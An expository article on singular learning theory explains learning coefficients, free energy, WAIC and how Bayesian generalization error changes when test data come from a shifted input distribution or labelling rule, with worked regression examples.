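# Singular learning theory when test data come from a different distribution

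## Bayesian learning in singular models and the kinds of distribution shift

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how quickly Bayesian learning improves with data in models where many parameter settings compute the same function. Neural networks are the best-known example; others include mixtures of normal distributions, hidden Markov models and matrix factorizations. Sumio Watanabe founded the theory around 2001, using a theorem from algebraic geometry to handle cases where the usual bell-curve approximation fails. Its main results are formulas that become exact as the sample grows, in which a single number, the learning coefficient, replaces the number of parameters used in classical statistics.

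The formulas for prediction error assume that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples, but often they do not. Two parameter settings that agree on every training input may then disagree on the new ones, and the training data alone cannot determine which will be right. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey meant to recruit mathematicians to the field, Levine (2026) asks the closely related question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

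### Models, posteriors and predictions

Each example pairs an input x with a label y. The input comes from a distribution q0(x), and the label follows a rule q(y|x), which may be noisy. The training set contains n such pairs, all independent.

A model is a family of candidate rules p(y|x,w), one for each value of the parameter w, a list of d real numbers. In a neural network, w is the list of weights. The model describes only the labels y given the inputs x. As Watanabe points out in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024), a regression model of this sort contains no estimate of the input distribution, so the model itself stays the same when that distribution changes.

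The prior φ(w) spreads one unit of probability over the parameters before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at w by the probability that w gives to the observed labels, then rescales so that the total is again one:

posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · p(y1|x1,w) · p(y2|x2,w) · … · p(yn|xn,w)

The predictive distribution is the average of p(y|x,w) over this posterior. The standard results concern this average, not the single best-fitting parameter, and in singular models the difference is large. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, warns that the best-fitting parameter in such models often diverges to infinity or predicts very badly.

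To score a prediction, the theory uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution q and a guess p, it is the average of log(q/p) when outcomes follow q. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. Two normal distributions of variance 1 whose means differ by μ have divergence μ²/2. Averaging the divergence over training inputs gives the training excess loss of a parameter:

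K0(w) = ∫ q0(x) ∫ q(y|x) log[ q(y|x) / p(y|x,w) ] dy dx

The ordinary average log loss is L(w) = S + K0(w), where S is the entropy of the labels given the inputs and is a lower bound on the loss of any model. The optimal set W0 contains every parameter that minimizes K0, and w0 stands for any one of them. If K0 is zero on W0, the model contains the true distribution, which statisticians then call realizable.

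A two-parameter regression shows all of this at work:

y = a·b·x + noise

Here w = (a, b), the noise is standard normal, and the prior is uniform over the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1. Let the truth be 0, so that the labels are pure noise. At input x the parameter (a, b) predicts mean a·b·x where the true mean is 0, which costs (a·b·x)²/2 nats. With E0[x²] for the average of x² under q0, the excess loss is

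K0(a, b) = ½ · E0[x²] · a²b²

Unless every input is zero, this vanishes exactly when a = 0 or b = 0. The optimal set W0 is therefore the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin.

### What makes a model singular

In the regular case of classical statistics, W0 is a single point and K0 curves upward from it in every direction, meaning that the matrix of second derivatives there is positive definite. The posterior then approaches a bell curve that narrows around that point as data accumulate. In every other case the model is singular for that truth. The product model is singular because moving any distance along either axis leaves every prediction unchanged, and at the origin the second derivatives are zero in both directions. Its posterior concentrates along the cross formed by the two axes, so a bell curve doesn't fit it however large n becomes.

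The crossing still has an effect, through the prior, if we drop the redundant parameter and work with the slope t = a·b, which alone determines the predictions. The uniform prior on (a, b) becomes a prior on t with density ½ log(1/|t|), which rises without limit as t approaches 0 and so puts extra probability near the simplest function, t = 0.

Deep networks have no comparable shortcut. Watanabe considers merging all parameters that compute the same function into one point, and finds that the merged space has infinitely many dimensions around a singularity. The same review concludes that nobody can hold a prior belief about a single weight in a network, because the weight has no fixed meaning, and that the prior is better regarded as part of the model's design.

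### The learning coefficient and its multiplicity

What decides how fast such a model learns is how much of the parameter space lies close to optimal. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters whose excess loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that V(ε) shrinks slowly, so a large share of the parameters remains nearly optimal even under a strict tolerance. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, put it in terms of information: λ is the number of extra bits one needs to specify a parameter when one halves an error that is already small.

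For the product model one can do the integral by hand. Take E0[x²] = 1. Excess loss below ε means |a·b| < s, with s = √(2ε), and the share of the square that meets this condition is

V(ε) = s · (1 + log(1/s))

For small ε this behaves like ε^½ · (−log ε), up to a constant. So λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The regular model y = a·x1 + b·x2 + noise also has two parameters. Its inputs are uncorrelated, each with mean square 1, and the truth is again 0. Its near-optimal set is a disc with V(ε) = πε/2, so λ = 1 and m = 1. At a tolerance of 0.01 nats, the near-optimal set covers 42% of the square in the product model and 1.6% in the regular one. At 0.0001 nats, the shares fall to 7.4% and 0.016%.

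A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1, because K0 is approximately quadratic near its minimum and the volume of the region where K0 < ε therefore scales as ε^(d/2). In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 if the prior is positive and finite on W0, and λ is the same for all such priors. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice in classical Bayesian statistics, does not meet this condition because it equals zero at singularities, and with it λ is at least d/2.

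For models too complicated to integrate directly, the general method uses a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. By the theorem, there is a change of coordinates that makes the excess loss locally a product of even powers, u1^(2k1) · u2^(2k2) · …, while the prior and the stretching of the coordinates together contribute powers h1, h2 and so on. Each coordinate with k above zero has a ratio (h+1)/(2k). λ is the smallest ratio at any point, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain it at the same point. The product model needs no change of coordinates. Both a and b have k = 1 and h = 0, so both ratios are 1/2, which again gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

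Finding the coordinates is hard, and exact values of λ are known only for particular families. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give the first algorithm guaranteed to finish with the exact value of λ for every polynomial in two variables. They applied it to small polynomial networks with repeated weights and found that λ can fall as layers are added, the opposite of what one would expect from counting parameters.

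λ belongs to the model, prior and truth jointly. If the true slope in the product model were ½ in place of 0, the optimal set would be the smooth curve a·b = ½, and m would drop to 1. Lau and colleagues stress that λ depends on the data distribution in singular models, unlike in regular ones. One general rule helps when comparing cases: if one excess loss is nowhere more than a constant times another, and the prior is the same, its λ is no larger than the other's.

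Practitioners usually have one trained network and no posterior, so Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient. It is the same volume exponent, measured in a small ball around a local minimum w* of the average loss. To estimate it, they sample parameters near w* from a posterior that weights the data by 1/log n, measure how far the average training loss rises above its value at w*, and multiply that rise by n/log n. A network whose loss changes little when its weights change slightly gets a low value. The samplers that work at the scale of modern networks are not guaranteed to converge, so an estimate may differ from the true λ.

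### Three standard results

The free energy of the training data is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together give to the labels:

F(n) = −log ∫ φ(w) · p(y1|x1,w) · … · p(yn|xn,w) dw

Information theorists read it as a code length, the number of nats needed to transmit the labels with this model. Its average over training sets is

E[F(n)] = n·L(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

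where L(w0) is the lowest average loss the model can reach and O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded. In words, every example costs at least L(w0), and not knowing the right parameter in advance adds a total of about λ log n. The slope version of the product model shows where each piece comes from. After n examples the data confine t to a window of width about 1/√n around 0. The prior probability of that window is about 1/√n times log n, up to a constant factor, and minus the logarithm of this is ½ log n − log log n.

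The same formula holds in each region of the parameter space, which creates a trade-off between loss and λ. Watanabe divides the space into regions, each with its own lowest loss and its own λ, and shows that the posterior concentrates in the region where n·(loss) + λ log n is smallest. Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 nats lower than region A but a λ higher by 10. The posterior concentrates in A until 0.01·n exceeds 10·log n, at around 9,100 examples, and then jumps to B. Prediction error depends instead on loss + λ/n, so B predicts better from 1,000 examples on. Between 1,000 and around 9,100 examples, the posterior therefore concentrates in the simpler region although the other would predict better, even when the test data come from the training distribution.

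The generalization error G0(n) is the expected divergence from the truth to the predictive distribution on a fresh input from q0. When the truth is in the model,

G0(n) = λ/n + o(1/n)

where o(1/n) stands for terms that shrink faster than 1/n. Doubling the data halves the error, and λ sets the scale. The formula follows from the free energy in a few steps, which *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) sketches for input-output models. The predictive probability of one more label is the ratio of the model's probability for n+1 labels to its probability for n. Taking logarithms and averaging,

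G0(n) = E[F(n+1)] − E[F(n)] − S

and the difference between λ log(n+1) and λ log n is about λ/n. Subtracting two approximations is not yet a proof, since the bounded terms could wobble. Watanabe closes the gap with a separate result that n·G0(n) converges to some limit. The errors must also add up to about λ log n, so the limit can only be λ.

The error is λ/n only to leading order. In the product model, the log log n term contributes a correction of about −1/(n log n), which shrinks very slowly relative to λ/n. By direct calculation, the true error is roughly a quarter below λ/n at a thousand examples and still about a seventh below it at a million.

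Neither formula helps directly with real data, because λ depends on the unknown truth. The widely applicable information criterion, WAIC, gets around this. It needs only the training data and samples from the posterior:

WAIC = (training loss of the predictive distribution) + (1/n) · Σ (posterior variance of log p(yi|xi,w))

The variance term measures how much the log probability of each training label varies across the posterior. It corrects for the tendency of training loss to underestimate the loss on new data. Averaged over training sets, WAIC equals the expected loss on new data up to terms smaller than 1/n, in both regular and singular models.

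*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) tests both results on 200 noisy 8-by-8 matrices whose true mean had rank 2. The model was a product of two matrices with inner dimension 6, far more than it needed. Here λ is 24, while d/2, half the number of free parameters, is 30 after discounting changes to the two factors that always cancel. The formula λ/n predicts an error of 0.120; over 200 repetitions, the measured average was 0.117 and the average WAIC estimate was 0.118. The Akaike information criterion, which is based on counting parameters, gave 0.150. With inner dimension 2, where λ = d/2 = 14, the methods agreed at about 0.07.

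The agreement holds only on average. For a single training set, the actual error and its WAIC estimate add up to about 2λ/n, so when one is high the other is low. The experiment shows this, since the typical gap between them in a single run was 0.049, the sum of their standard deviations (0.025 and 0.024).

### What the results assume

Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, set out the conditions compactly. The examples are independent and all come from one distribution. The parameter set is compact, meaning closed and bounded, with some interior and a well-behaved boundary. The prior is a non-negative analytic function times a smooth positive one. The log-likelihood ratio f = log[p(y|x,w0)/p(y|x,w)] varies analytically with w, which roughly means that a convergent power series describes it near every point, and its sixth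 power has a finite average. (Watanabe's 2010 paper asks for the eighth.)

The remaining condition, relatively finite variance, requires the average of f to be at least c times the average of f² for some constant c > 0. This limits the random variation of the loss near the optimal set. In the product model, the average of f is ½·E0[x²]·a²b², and the average of f² is E0[x²]·a²b² plus a term in a⁴b⁴. The ratio of the second average to the first stays bounded over the square as long as the inputs have a finite fourth moment, so the condition holds. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows that it always holds when the truth is in the model or the model is regular for it. A singular model that does not contain the truth may violate it, and the free energy can then grow differently. A large network trained on real data is likely to be a model of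 this kind.

All three results are also limits, and they don't specify how large n must be. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) makes the same criticism, adds that the technical conditions are often hard to check, and develops a finite-sample version.

### When test data come from elsewhere

The assumption that data are independent and come from one distribution can fail in two ways. The training examples may depend on one another, like successive frames of a video, in which case even the free energy formula is no longer guaranteed to hold. Or the training examples may be independent and identically distributed, but the test data come from another distribution. Watanabe's 2022 review refers to existing work on this second case, but the general problem of extending the theory beyond independent, identically distributed data is still open, as Sergeant-Perthuis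 and colleagues say.

A distribution over labelled examples has two factors, the input distribution and the labelling rule, and either can change. Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes from q0(x) to q1(x) while q(y|x) stays the same. For example, a packing house might train a program to estimate an apple's weight from its diameter using small early fruit, then run it in autumn on large fruit. Apples of a given diameter weigh the same as before, but large diameters are now common. Under concept shift, the labelling rule changes. For example, if a program predicts an apple's shelf price from its weight and shops raise their prices, identical apples get different labels than before.

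The density ratio ρ(x) = q1(x)/q0(x) measures covariate shift at each input x. If apples of about 8 cm make up 2% of the training fruit and 10% of the autumn fruit, ρ is 5 at that size. M is the largest value of ρ over all inputs. If the autumn fruit includes sizes that never occurred in training, ρ is infinite at those sizes and no finite M exists. As long as q0 covers every input that q1 can produce, the mean of any quantity under q1 equals the mean under q0 of that quantity times ρ(x).

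Each training quantity has a test counterpart. K1(w) is the excess loss of w on test data, W1 is the set of parameters that minimize it, and the shifted error G1(n) is the expected divergence from the truth to the predictive distribution on inputs from q1, after training on n examples from q0. In the product model, covariate shift only replaces E0[x²] with E1[x²], the average of x² under q1, so K1 = ½·E1[x²]·a²b². Concept shift to a true slope of ½ gives K1 = ½·E1[x²]·(a·b − ½)². The new optimal set is the curve a·b = ½, which does not intersect the two lines that are optimal for the training distribution. More data from the old rule would only concentrate the posterior closer to those lines.

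The free energy depends only on the training data, so its formula stays the same when the test distribution changes. The λ/n law and the WAIC guarantee both refer to new examples from q0, so they change when the test data come from q1 instead. One way to address this is to use PCIC, a relative of WAIC for weighted data.

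## How a change of test distribution alters the generalization formula

The λ/n law is derived from the free energy by treating the test example as one more training example, which is not valid when the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

### Where the derivation uses the training distribution

For a single data set, before any averaging, the identity behind that derivation is

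(log loss on example n+1) = F(n+1) − F(n)

This is pure algebra, so it holds for any input and label, whatever distribution they come from. The distribution matters only when taking averages. If example n+1 comes from q0 like the others, the average of F(n+1) is the ordinary free energy of n+1 training examples, which contains the term λ log(n+1), and the λ/n law follows.

If example n+1 comes from q1, the left side is the test loss we want. But F(n+1) is then the free energy of n examples from q0 and one from q1. The free energy formula assumes identically distributed examples, so replacing E[F(n+1)] with λ log(n+1) is no longer justified. The formula still holds for E[F(n)].

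The literature usually assumes from the start that training and test data come from the same distribution. Watanabe's 2022 review assumes that the training sample and the test variable are independent draws from one unknown distribution. *Stochastic complexity of Bayesian networks* (2012) likewise takes training and test samples from the same true distribution before deriving the generalization error. For models that predict labels from inputs, *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) defines the error with a single input density p(x).

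Watanabe also has a second derivation, which works directly with the posterior and uses the assumption in a different place. When the truth is in the model, the error for large n is approximately

(posterior average of K0) − ½ · (average posterior variance of log p(y|x,w) on new examples)

On average over training sets, the first term is (λ + ν)/n and the second is ν/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log probability of a new label varies across the posterior. The two ν's cancel, leaving λ/n, because of an identity that links the random noise in the training loss to the posterior variance on new examples. This identity holds only when the training and new examples come from the same distribution. When test inputs come from q1, K1 replaces K0 in the first term, and the variance in the second is averaged over q1. The posterior still concentrates where K0 is small, and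 λ and ν don't determine the average of K1 there.

### The shifted stochastic complexity

Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues (2007), in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error When Training and Test Distributions Are Different*, dealt with the problem by giving the mixed sequence a free energy of its own. Watanabe was one of the five authors. They use the older name stochastic complexity, and their analysis needs two versions of it, both averaged over data sets and both counting only the nats above the entropy of the labels:

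- U0(n) is the ordinary stochastic complexity of n examples from q0. In the notation used so far, it equals E[F(n)] − nS.
- U1(n+1) is the shifted stochastic complexity of n+1 examples, of which the first n come from q0 and only the last comes from q1.

The algebraic identity then gives both errors exactly, at every n:

G0(n) = U0(n+1) − U0(n)

G1(n) = U1(n+1) − U0(n)

Subtracting the first line from the second shows the price of the shift:

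G1(n) − G0(n) = U1(n+1) − U0(n+1)

So the extra error equals the change in stochastic complexity when a single example out of n+1 comes from q1 instead of q0.

To get a formula for large n, assume that both quantities have an expansion of the same form, for i = 0 and i = 1:

Ui(n) = ai·n + bi·log n + ci + di/n + …

Put n+1 into the shifted version and subtract the ordinary one:

G1(n) = (a1 − a0)·n + a1 + b1·log(n+1) − b0·log n + (c1 − c0) + d1/(n+1) − d0/n + …

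The test error cannot grow without limit. The log loss of an averaged prediction is at most the average of the individual log losses, so G1(n) never exceeds the largest value of K1, which is finite in the usual setting of a compact parameter set and a continuous K1. The terms in n and log n must therefore vanish, which forces a1 = a0 and b1 = b0. Since log(n+1) − log n is about 1/n, what remains is

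G1(n) = a0 + (c1 − c0) + (b0 + d1 − d0)/n + o(1/n)

Here a0 is the lowest training excess loss the model can reach, which is zero if the model contains the truth, and b0 is λ. Without a shift, U1 and U0 are the same function, so the differences c1 − c0 and d1 − d0 vanish and the formula returns to a0 + λ/n. With a shift, the limit of the error depends on c1 − c0 and its rate depends on d1 − d0. Yamazaki and colleagues stress above all that a shift makes lower-order terms important, although one can otherwise ignore them.

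### Why the small terms now decide the answer

A regression with two inputs makes the constants visible. Take y = a·x1 + b·x2 + noise, with standard normal noise and a true value of zero for both slopes. The model was regular when both inputs varied. Suppose now that x1 is always 1 or −1 in training and x2 is always 0. Every value of b then fits equally well, the optimal set is the line a = 0, and λ is 1/2 although the model has two parameters. If each slope has a standard normal prior, one can do the integrals exactly:

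U0(n) = ½ log(n+1) − n/(2(n+1)) = ½ log n − ½ + 1/n + …

So a0 = 0, b0 = 1/2, c0 = −1/2 and d0 = 1. The table compares three test distributions after the same training.

| Test inputs | c1 − c0 | d1 − d0 | Limit of G1(n) | Coefficient of 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = ±1, x2 = 0 (no shift) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x1 = ±2, x2 = 0 | 0 | 3/2 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = ±1 | 0.097 | −1/2 | 0.097 | 0 |

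After 100 examples, the three errors are 0.0049, 0.019 and 0.097 nats. After 10,000, the first two fall to 0.00005 and 0.0002, while the third stays at 0.097. The learning coefficient is 1/2 in every row because it depends on the training distribution, which all three rows share.

In the second row, the model applies its estimate of a to inputs twice as large, which quadruples the squared error in the mean. In the third row, it has to use b, about which the training data contain no information. Its prediction there is an average over the prior, and more data of the same kind cannot improve it. The λ/n term disappears because d1 − d0 = −1/2 cancels b0 = 1/2.

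The constant c0 is negligible in the free energy. After 10,000 examples of this regression, the average free energy is about 14,190 nats, most of it entropy, so a difference of 0.097 is less than one part in 100,000. But the prediction error is a small difference between two large totals. If there is no shift, the same constant appears in both totals and cancels, but under a shift the two constants belong to different sequences, and the difference between them can be the entire error.

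λ can't replace these constants either, because it is an exponent computed from K0 and the prior, not from K1. As long as the prior is positive and finite on the optimal set, λ doesn't depend on how the prior spreads its probability there, whereas c1 − c0 can. For example, increasing the standard deviation of the prior on b from 1 to 10 leaves λ at 1/2 but raises the limit in the third row from 0.097 to 1.8 nats. Even the ordinary constant c0 is complicated. Watanabe expresses it as an average over a Gaussian process, a random function that describes the noise in the training loss near the optimal set, combined with an integral of the prior over the most singular part of that set.

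Regular models offer an independent check on the 1/n coefficient. As *Asymptotically Constant-Risk Predictive Densities When the Distributions of Data and Target Variables Are Different* recalls, the expected divergence in such models depends on the trace of a product of two matrices, the inverse Fisher information of the data and the Fisher information of the target. (Fisher information measures how precisely one observation pins down the parameters.) With n independent training examples, this gives

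G1(n) ≈ (1/(2n)) · trace(I0⁻¹ · I1)

where I0 and I1 are the information matrices for one training example and one test example. If the two are equal, the trace is d and the formula returns d/(2n), which is λ/n. In the second row of the table, where only a matters, I0 is 1 and I1 is 4, so the coefficient is 2, as the expansion found.

The limit can also be positive in a regular model if the model does not contain the truth. Suppose the true mean is x² and the model fits a line through the origin, y = t·x, to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best slope is 3/4, and its training excess loss is only 0.006 nats. At a test input of 2, the true mean is 4 and the line predicts 1.5, giving an excess loss of 3.1 nats. The labelling rule is the same in training and test, and more data only bring the slope closer to 3/4. Statisticians developed importance weighting for this case.

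The expansion does not determine which models have c1 = c0. This depends on how the optimal sets W0 and W1 are related.

### What the expansion assumes

The expansion assumes a term d0/n, which the free energy theorem does not establish, because the theorem stops at the constant term with a remainder that tends to zero. The shifted version also requires such an expansion for the mixed sequence. The exact identity G1(n) = U1(n+1) − U0(n) does not depend on either expansion.

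The assumed form also has no log log n term, although the product model y = a·b·x has one because its multiplicity is m = 2. This omission is harmless. If we add a multiple of log log n to both expansions, the multiples must be equal for the error to stay bounded, and after the subtraction they contribute about −(m−1)/(n log n), which shrinks faster than 1/n.

Ties between different predictions are harder to handle. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) shows that if several different distributions in the model are equally close to the truth, both the free energy and the generalization loss contain terms that the usual analysis lacks. A case with two candidates suggests where these terms come from. If two wrong distributions have the same average loss, their total losses on n training examples still differ by a random amount of order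 √n. The posterior puts more weight on the one with the lower total loss, which lowers the average free energy by a multiple of √n. The increase in average free energy from n to n+1 examples therefore contributes a term of order 1/√n to the error, which is far larger than λ/n for large n and is missing from the expansion above.

### An upper bound, and a criterion for choosing models

Yamazaki and colleagues also establish an upper bound on the shifted error, under what they call a very general setting. For covariate shift with a finite largest density ratio M, a bound that needs no expansion takes one line to derive. Let D(x) be the divergence from the true labelling rule to the predictive distribution at input x, averaged over training sets. It is never negative, so

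G1(n) = ∫ q1(x) D(x) dx = ∫ q0(x) ρ(x) D(x) dx ≤ M · G0(n)

This holds for every n, in both regular and singular models. If the density ratio for the autumn apples never exceeds 5, the error on them is at most five times the error on early fruit.

The bound also constrains the constants of the expansion. When the model contains the truth and G0(n) tends to zero, G1(n) must also tend to zero, so c1 = c0. The coefficient b0 + d1 − d0 is then at most Mλ, so under these conditions λ appears again, as part of an upper bound on the test error.

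When the model does not contain the truth, the bound is much weaker, because G0(n) tends to a0 and the bound shows only that the limiting test error is at most M·a0. When the model does contain the truth, a finite M is sufficient but not necessary for the error to vanish. In the second row of the table, the test inputs ±2 never occur in training, so ρ is infinite there and the bound gives no information, yet the error is only about four times as large as without the shift. Because the model is linear, its fit at ±1 also determines its predictions at ±2, and a density ratio does not account for the model's form.

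The 2007 paper also proposes a new variant of stochastic complexity for choosing a model and its hyperparameters (settings such as the width of the prior) under a particular distribution change. The regression with two inputs shows why the ordinary version is inadequate. Priors on b of width 1 and width 10 give the same free energy on every possible training set, because b always multiplies zero in training, so free energy can't be used to choose between them. Yet on the inputs in the third row their errors are 0.097 and 1.8 nats, and U1(n+1) differs between them by the same 1.7 nats.

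Unlike the ordinary free energy, a criterion based on U1 requires knowing or assuming the test distribution q1. It also requires averaging over the label of the last example, which is unknown for a new input. Where training inputs cover the test inputs, reweighted training labels can be used instead.

### Experiments and later reception

Later in 2007, Yamazaki and Watanabe tested the theory in *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift*. They concentrated on non-regular models because earlier work on Bayesian learning under covariate shift had mostly covered regular ones. They report that the experiments support the theoretical findings on what changes the generalization error and on its upper bound. They also observed that the model's basis function, the fixed function of the input from which the model builds its output, is important in some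 cases.

The formulas make that observation plausible. Even a regular model with one parameter can illustrate it. Take two such models, y = t·x and y = t·tanh(x), where tanh levels off at 1 and −1. Let the true t be 0, the training inputs uniform between −1 and 1, and the test inputs 3 or −3. Both models contain the truth and have λ = 1/2. By the trace formula, the shift multiplies the error by 27 in the first model and by about 4 in the second, because x keeps growing outside the training range and tanh(x) hardly does. Neither λ nor the distance between the input distributions reflects this difference, since both are the same for the two models.

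Watanabe gives the 2007 result one sentence in the 2022 review, writing that performance under different training and test distributions has been "clarified". That is fair for the structure of the problem, since the expansion identifies which terms matter, but it does not give their values. Exact values of λ are known for several families of singular models, while the general expansion provides no comparable results for c1 − c0 or d1 − d0.

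### When the labelling rule changes

So far only the inputs have changed. The exact identity also covers concept shift, provided that the last example in U1(n+1) takes its label from the new rule as well as its input from q1. Suppose the model learns the old rule exactly as n grows, at the test inputs as well as the training inputs. Its predictive distribution then tends to the old rule, and its error tends to the average divergence between the two rules. Call this limit D:

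D = ∫ q1(x) · KL(new rule at x ‖ old rule at x) dx

The limit D does not depend on the learning coefficient λ, so a model with a different λ that also learned the old rule would have the same limit. In the product model, changing the true slope from 0 to ½ gives D = E1[x²]/8, or 0.125 nats if the test inputs have mean square 1. D is infinite if the new rule produces labels that are impossible under the old one.

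More training data can even make the predictions worse. Return to a regression with one slope, inputs of 1 or −1, a standard normal prior and an old slope of 0. Let the new slope be s, so that D = s²/2. The exact calculation gives

G1(n) = D + (½ − D)/n + o(1/n)

As data accumulate, the error falls towards its limit if D is below ½ and rises towards it if D is above ½. With s = 2, it rises from 1.10 nats before training to 1.87 after 10 examples and 1.99 after 100, approaching a limit of 2. Before training, the predictions are based on many possible slopes, including some near 2. Training narrows these to slopes near 0, which increases the error under the new rule.

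Classical learning theory arrives at a similar floor by another method. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a bound for classifiers trained on one distribution and tested on another. With high probability, the test error is at most the sum of four terms:

- the lowest test error that any classifier in the class can reach
- a cost of learning, proportional to the square root of (VC dimension)/n, where the VC dimension measures how flexible the class is
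- twice the average difference between the two labelling rules over the training inputs
- twice the total variation distance between the input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs

Only the error from learning shrinks with n. Tian points out that the two terms for the shift may be too loose because they do not depend on the class of classifiers. The fourth term in particular stays positive under any covariate shift, whereas the bound M·G0(n) goes to zero with G0(n) if M is finite.

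The formula for D assumes that the old rule is defined at every test input. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails when training and test inputs do not cover the same region, and that existing bounds then become loose and impossible to estimate from samples. Its replacement definitions use entropic optimal transport, a smoothed method of matching one distribution to another with the least total movement, and work whether or not the regions overlap. In the apple example, if the training data contain no weights for fruit above 9 cm, a wrong prediction at 10 cm could mean that the rule has changed or that the model never learned this part of it.

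## When the training data determine behavior on the test data

In the regression with two inputs, training at x1 = ±1 was enough to predict at x1 = ±2 but not at x2 = ±1, although neither pair of test inputs occurred in training. This is because the optimal set for training, W0, is the line a = 0, which is also the optimal set W1 for tests at x1 = ±2. For tests at x2 = ±1, W1 is the line b = 0, which meets W0 in a single point.

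The favorable case has two conditions. First, some parameter must reproduce the labelling rule at every training and test input, so the minimum values of K0 and K1 are both zero. Second, W0 must lie inside W1, meaning that every parameter that predicts perfectly on the training inputs also predicts perfectly on the test inputs. As n grows, the posterior concentrates near W0, where K1 is zero, so the shifted error G1(n) tends to zero at a rate that depends on the shift and the model.

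### When the density ratio is bounded

If the density ratio never exceeds a finite M, then W0 automatically lies inside W1. The bound G1(n) ≤ M·G0(n) holds because the divergence is never negative at any input, and the same reasoning applies to a single parameter:

K1(w) ≤ M·K0(w)

Wherever K0 is zero, K1 must be zero too. If ρ also never falls below some r > 0, the shifted error has a lower bound as well:

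r·G0(n) ≤ G1(n) ≤ M·G0(n)

A few rare inputs can make M enormous, or infinite, while most of the test distribution is well covered. In that case we can apply the bound only where ρ is at most some cutoff B. Let D* be the largest divergence that any parameter has at any test input, and suppose it is finite. The predictive distribution can do no worse than D* at any input, which gives

G1(n) ≤ B·G0(n) + D*·(share of test inputs with ρ > B)

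If the ratio is at most 5 for 98% of the autumn apples, the error on autumn apples is at most 5·G0(n) + 0.02·D*, no matter how rare the remaining sizes were in training.

Boundedness also limits how the learning coefficient can change. Let λ0 and λ1 be the coefficients computed from K0 and K1 with the same prior, so that λ1/n is the error of a model both trained and tested on q1. By the comparison rule in Watanabe's 2024 review, λ1 ≤ λ0 whenever K1 ≤ c·K0 for some constant c. Every parameter with K0 < ε has K1 < c·ε, so the region where K1 < c·ε has at least as much volume as the region where K0 < ε. The constant c doesn't change the exponent of ε in the volume, which is the learning coefficient.

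Watanabe states the rule for any two loss functions, so it applies directly to covariate shift. If the ratio is bounded above, then λ1 ≤ λ0. If it is also bounded below, then K0 ≤ K1/r, so λ0 ≤ λ1 and the two are equal. The multiplicities are also equal, because each volume lies between two rescaled copies of the other. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) uses the same kind of comparison to simplify calculations. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, it shows that near the optimal set the Kullback-Leibler divergence lies between two constant multiples of the sum of squared errors in the probabilities. One can then compute λ from the squared errors, which are usually polynomials.

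If the ratio ρ is only bounded above, λ1 can be strictly smaller than λ0. In the regression with two slopes, for example, half the training inputs might have x1 = ±1 and x2 = 0, and the other half x1 = 0 and x2 = ±1. If all test inputs are of the first kind, then ρ is 2 on the first kind and 0 on the second, λ0 is 1, and λ1 is 1/2. The test error is about 1/n, because only half the training examples carry information about the slope that the test uses. It would be about λ1/n = 1/(2n) if the model had been trained on n examples from q1.

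### The factor multiplying 1/n

Even when λ is the same under both distributions, the test error need not be λ/n. For a regular model, the trace formula replaces λ with half the trace of I0⁻¹·I1, where I0 and I1 are the Fisher information of one training example and one test example. This is because, after n examples, the estimated parameter differs from the true one by a random vector δ with covariance matrix approximately I0⁻¹/n, and an error of δ increases the test loss by about ½·δᵀI1δ nats.

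I0 determines how precisely the training data constrain the parameters in each direction, and I1 determines how much an error in that direction increases the test loss.

The factor can depend on the true parameter as well as on the two input distributions. Consider logistic regression with one weight, where a label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), trained at x = 1 and tested at x = 2. If the true w is 0, the test error is four times the training error. If w is 2, it is only 0.67 times as large, because the label at x = 2 is then 1 with probability 0.98 and a small error in w hardly changes the prediction. *Asymptotically Constant-Risk Predictive Densities* studies logistic regressions in which the trace has a single maximum over the parameters. No fixed prior can then give the same 1/n coefficient for every true parameter. The paper constructs a prior that puts increasing weight near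 that maximum as n grows, which lowers the worst-case error, but only by a term of order n^(−3/2).

The trace formula is a limit, but Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) prove a finite-sample version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. Their result is for maximum likelihood, which picks the single best-fitting parameter instead of averaging over a posterior. Once n passes a threshold, the test excess loss is, with high probability, at most a constant times trace/n, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no other method trained on the same data can do much better, in the sense that for any estimator, some true parameter in the neighborhood considered gives an expected excess loss of at least trace/(50n).

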